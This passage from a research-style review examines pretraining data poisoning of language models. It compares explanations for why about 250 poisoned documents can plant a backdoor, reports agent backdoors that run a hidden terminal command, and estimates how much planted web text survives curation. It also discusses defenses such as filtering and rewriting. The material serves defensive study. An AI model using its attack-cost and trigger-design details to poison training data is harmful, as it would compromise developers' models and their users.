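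Finally, the payload has to be simple. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that the 250-document result covers only gibberish payloads in models far smaller than current frontier systems, and doesn't show that complex payloads would work.

### What each account implies

The accounts' predictions differ most for small models trained on a lot of data. The estimates in the next table start from 250 documents for the 13B model and apply the scaling from earlier sections to two models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens.

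| Account | 750 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut feature, trigger absent from clean text | 250 | 250 |
| Low interference, trigger absent from clean text | 250 | 250 |
| Low interference, trigger in one clean document in 2 million | 7,600 | 7,600 |
| Memorization (a = b = 0.5) | 250 | 2,400 |
| Spare capacity, network already full | 140 | 25,000 |

The half- and double-data runs already count against the last row, at least for models of up to 2 billion parameters.

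If the memorization explanation is right, the number of poisoned documents needed stays roughly constant only while model size grows with the training data. The type of trigger matters little, and a small model with a long training run is the safest. More clean data would then be an effective defense, and so would following Wei and colleagues' advice to dilute sensitive text in a larger corpus. Deduplication would help against repeated documents but not against 250 different ones, which is what the pretraining experiment used.

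If the shortcut account is right, adding ordinary text would not weaken the attack, and the triggers to worry about are simple strings that occur only in the poison. Counterexamples would help by making the trigger less reliable. With 250 poisoned documents and 1,000 counterexamples, the attack success rate could not go much above 20%. Deduplication should help only a little, because a model learns the trigger less well from copies than from different documents.

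If low interference is the explanation, the number of poisoned documents needed would also stay flat as the corpus grows, but only for triggers with no near neighbors in clean text. Triggers made of common words would need more poisoned documents in a larger corpus. Adding clean data would therefore help more when it contains text similar to the trigger, and another trillion tokens of ordinary prose would do little against an odd string.

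If spare capacity explains why so few documents are enough, a large model would be vulnerable to any trigger, and there would be little reason to expect deduplication or counterexamples to help. Training on more data per parameter might help. Few developers would choose a model's size for that reason, but they could at least test the models with the most spare capacity first.

A developer adding counterexamples wouldn't know the trigger. Including 1,000 normal passages of 100 tokens for each of 100,000 odd strings would take 10 billion tokens, only 0.07% of a corpus of 15 trillion. But a trigger could be any of the 10 billion ordered pairs of those strings. Missing the exact trigger might not matter much under low interference, since passages with similar strings also oppose the backdoor. Under the shortcut account, only passages with the exact trigger oppose it. The test with near-triggers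 would therefore also show whether counterexamples can work as a general defense.

#### How good a filter has to be

Filtering is the one measure that helps under all four accounts, because it lowers the number of poisoned documents directly. If an attacker gets K documents into the raw data and a filter removes a share r of them, the backdoor fails when

K · (1 − r) < k*.

If an attacker places 2,500 poisoned documents, a filter has to catch more than 90% of them if k* is 250, but only 66% if k* is 840. If k* were 14,400, as it would be if the attack needed a constant fraction of the training data, no filter would be necessary. Hu and colleagues argue that a small, constant count means filters need near-perfect recall, but by this calculation they need it only when the attacker can place many times k* documents.

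Monitoring the model's general quality can't replace a filter. The damage that Halder and colleagues measured depends on the fraction of training data that is poisoned, and a few hundred documents in 15 trillion tokens would change ordinary performance far too little to detect.

### A harder payload

Hu and colleagues ran the most realistic test of a demanding payload so far. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that works in a computer's terminal. This post-training had three stages: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets a reward for solving them. The payload was a fixed terminal command.

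They used two kinds of trigger, a rare string and what they call an ordinary string, which was any file path containing a certain name. The next table gives success rates after all three stages, with the range over three seeds in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary string, at least one of 32 tries | Ordinary string, single try | Rare string, at least one of 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
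| 0.6B | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

The figures for 32 tries make sense for an agent, which may meet the trigger many times, but they look much higher than the attack success rates in other studies. Comparing them with the single-try rates also shows that the backdoor worked repeatedly on some prompts and apparently not at all on most. In one 4B run with the rare string, the payload appeared in 4.0% of single tries. If every prompt were equally likely to produce it, 73% of prompts would do so at least once in 32 tries, but only 20% did. Memorization predicts roughly this pattern, though the wording of a prompt could matter for other reasons.

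Success rose with model size although the data and the poison were the same, as the memorization and spare-capacity accounts predict. The 0.6B and 1.7B models have the same number of layers, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of width. But their ranges of success across seeds overlap for both triggers. All three sizes also used the same peak learning rate, which was probably relatively high for the wider models and so favored the backdoor in them. Larger models are also better at writing commands in general. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain a rare association through post-training more easily.

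#### Fewer documents

In further runs, each with one seed, Hu and colleagues used less poison and trained every model on a roughly Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. The table shows the share of prompts for which a model that had completed all post-training produced the payload in at least one of 32 tries.

| Model and corpus | Documents | Rare string | Ordinary string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, 15 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
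| 0.6B, 15 billion tokens | 2,500 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.6B, 15 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.6% | Not run |
| 1.7B, 40 billion tokens | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.7B, 40 billion tokens | 2,500 | Not run | 0.0% |
| 1.7B, 40 billion tokens | 50,000 | 20.8% | Not run |
| 4B, 100 billion tokens | 250 | Not run | 0.0% |
| 4B, 100 billion tokens | 2,500 | 1.4% | Not run |
| 4B, 100 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.8% | Not run |

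Attack success in these results doesn't rise consistently with either the number or the fraction of poisoned documents. With 50,000 documents, the attack worked far better on the 1.7B model than on the smaller or larger one, and better than in any of the three 1.7B runs with 0.1% poison, which had about 500,000 documents. Results for this payload evidently vary a lot between training runs. In the 4B model, 2,500 documents unexpectedly worked better than 50,000. The same happened on a second set of prompts (1.7% against 0.4%), so it probably reflects a difference between the two trained models rather than the choice of test prompts.

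The effect of 2,500 documents is real but small. A rate of 1.4% means about 14 of 1,000 prompts, or about 22 successes in 32,000 tries. The same tasks without the trigger produced no successes.

#### Why this doesn't settle the question of a constant count

Hu and colleagues have no two runs that differ only in the amount of clean data, so they can't test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. The zeros at 250 documents show that this payload needs more poisoned documents than gibberish does, but k* could still be constant, with a larger value for this payload.

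Fine-tuning results suggest that this can happen. Pallakonda and colleagues used an extra tool call as the payload and found that backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The same runs showed no steady trend when sorted by poison fraction. The harder behavior seems to have raised the number of poisoned examples needed without making that number scale with the dataset, although the amount of benign data varied only fourfold.

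Post-training is a second obstacle. The backdoor was hard to measure before fine-tuning, so if it shows no effect after post-training, the model could have never learned the association, or post-training could have removed it. Comparing the payload's log-probability in the pretrained model with that in an otherwise identical model trained without the poison might show which happened.

The gap between the two triggers is also hard to interpret. The rare string was in a block of text attached to an unrelated task, whereas the file path was part of the user's own request. Hu and colleagues also excluded requests to download or install something when testing the rare string, but tested the file paths with requests to set up software, where a command like the payload is less out of place. Moving the rare string to a random place in the task changed little (12.5% against 10.5% for the 4B model),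 so its exact position probably doesn't explain the gap. A fair comparison would test both triggers in both kinds of task, and could use a harmless payload, such as a switch of language.

The more ordinary trigger worked better, which seems to count against the low-interference account. But this is weak evidence until someone tests the effect of the trigger separately from that of its setting.

### What survives post-training

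In 2024, before the constant count was reported, Zhang and colleagues tested whether poisoning persists through fine-tuning and preference training. They tried four payloads, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned. Three had a measurable effect after the later training: producing gibberish, repeating the user's prompt, and favouring one product or claim, which needed no trigger. The fourth, complying with harmful requests, did not.

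The earlier study also lowered the poisoned fraction step by step for the gibberish backdoor. The backdoor clearly survived from 0.001% (1 million of the 100 billion tokens) upwards, but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). The limits of 100 and 250 documents in the 2025 experiment correspond to 168,000 and 420,000 tokens, which are between those two values. The two studies therefore agree when poison is measured in tokens, even though the earlier one reported its result as a fraction. Their document counts may agree less closely because the documents had different lengths.

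Souly and colleagues found a case where a backdoor did not last. They fine-tuned poisoned Pythia models on 2,000 German questions with English answers. The attack success rate fell almost to zero, whether or not they had first trained the models on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

Low interference is one simple explanation for these results. Safety training includes refusals of harmful requests, so it directly trains the model against a backdoor that produces compliance. English answers to German questions directly train it against switching to German. Nothing in normal post-training trains it against writing gibberish after an odd string. But the poisoned models of 2024 often wrote incoherent text when the harmful-request trigger was present, so they may never have been capable enough to learn that payload. Zhang and colleagues had trained them on only about 5% of the data in a full run.

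The effect of model size on persistence seems to vary. Larger agents kept more of the planted behavior, whereas *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that larger models kept less of a planted preference. That study used smaller models than the agent experiments, no trigger and a different kind of post-training. Neither trend can be safely extrapolated to a frontier model until someone tests both the behavior and the preference in the same pipeline.

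### How much planted text gets through curation

All of these experiments put the poison straight into the training data. Text on the public web first has to get through crawling, text extraction and several filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026) estimates how often a planted comment would get through these steps. The researchers replaced comments on archived web pages with their own text, then ran the pages through the open pipeline behind the Olmo 3 models.

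| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| Page passes language filters | 40.4% |
| Page passes quality filters | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

At that rate, 250 surviving documents would require attempts on about 190,000 randomly chosen pages, and 840 would require about 630,000. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. Where one exists, about one planted comment in 25 would survive. The planted text itself seemed to have little effect on filtering, since pages with their natural comments passed only slightly more often (7.2% against 5.5%). Removing duplicate documents made no difference.

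Multiplying this estimate by the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment would not give a reliable cost for an attack. The planted comments were fluent questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents contained hundreds of random tokens, which quality filters should catch far more often. The researchers also used a single pipeline, and protections against automated posting may make fewer pages accessible than they assumed.

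Rewriting is a more promising defense against odd triggers. Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training on them. When the researchers did this to poisoned pages, gibberish survived in 1.2% of them, a rare trigger string in 6.7%, and claims in ordinary prose in 65.3%. If k* is a fixed count, an attacker would have to place about 15 times as many documents at a 6.7% survival rate, but only about 1.5 times as many at 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore work best against the triggers that are most dangerous according to the shortcut and low-interference accounts, but it protects only the part of the corpus that developers rewrite.

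A filter that looks for the planted behavior cannot catch every poisoning attack. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues) showed that a model can learn a target behavior that appears nowhere in its training data.

### How frontier runs differ, and how to test it

Small experiments could check several features of frontier training that the published runs lack.

Many developers end pretraining with mid-training, a phase that gives more weight to selected, high-quality data. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows what this does to a backdoor. It could weaken a backdoor learned from the earlier web data. It could also strengthen one if a poisoned document got into the selected data and the model trained on it several times. To test this, one could take a 600M model that has trained on 500 poisoned documents and split the run at 90% of training. One copy would finish on the usual mixture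 and the other on selected data, with the same learning rates. A third model would train without poison up to that point, then get all its poisoned documents in the selected data. If the backdoor fades equally in the first two, mid-training offers no more protection than finishing on the usual mixture.

Large models today are often mixtures of experts. Suppose a model has 256 experts and uses 8 for each token. If the trigger always reaches the same 8, each of them trains on all 250 poisoned documents, whereas under random routing each expert trains on only about 8 of the 250. The required number of poisoned documents, k*, could be very different in the two cases. One could train a small mixture-of-experts model and two dense models, one with the same number of active parameters and one with the same total. Measuring k* for all three and recording which experts receive the trigger would show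 whether routing protects the model or whether only total size matters.

The agent experiment used only a short period of reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues went through 200 tasks ten times in batches of 32, or about 60 batches, with a penalty that kept the model close to its earlier behavior. In the 4B model, the attack success rate with the ordinary string was 91.3% before this stage and 92.7% after it. Frontier developers train for far longer. A longer test would need only a small model with a language-switch backdoor and a set of arithmetic problems. Researchers could measure the attack success rate after 60, 600 and 6,000 batches, with and without the penalty. If interference is low, the backdoor should fade slowly, because the model never sees the trigger during this training.

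Batch size is easy to overlook. A larger batch gives each poisoned document less weight, but Adam-type optimizers partly compensate, since they divide each update by the typical size of recent gradients. If random variation dominates those gradients, their size falls with the square root of the batch size B, and one document moves the parameters by an amount proportional to

learning rate / √B.

If developers raise the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size B, as some do, the number of poisoned documents needed, k*, should not change. If they keep the learning rate fixed, a batch 16 times as large should require about four times as many documents. Training a 600M model with batches of 0.5, 2 and 8 million tokens under both rules would test this and show how much the near-constant count depended on the training recipe.

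The most direct test would use a frontier run. Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers deliberately plant harmless backdoors in large runs, at different rates, and check them at the end of the pipeline. Twenty triggers with an average of 500 documents each would take up about 17 million tokens, or roughly one in a million of the tokens in a 15-trillion-token run. Some triggers could be made-up words and others pairs of common words, with counts from 100 to 2,000 documents. Bordt and Pawelczyk have already put two of the 2024 backdoors into a single run alongside other experiments, though at much higher poison fractions. The developer would have to keep the triggers secret or remove the backdoors before release so that users couldn't set them off. One such run would replace the extrapolation from 260 billion tokens with a measurement. It would also show whether common-word triggers have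 become harder to plant than made-up ones, as the low-interference explanation predicts.
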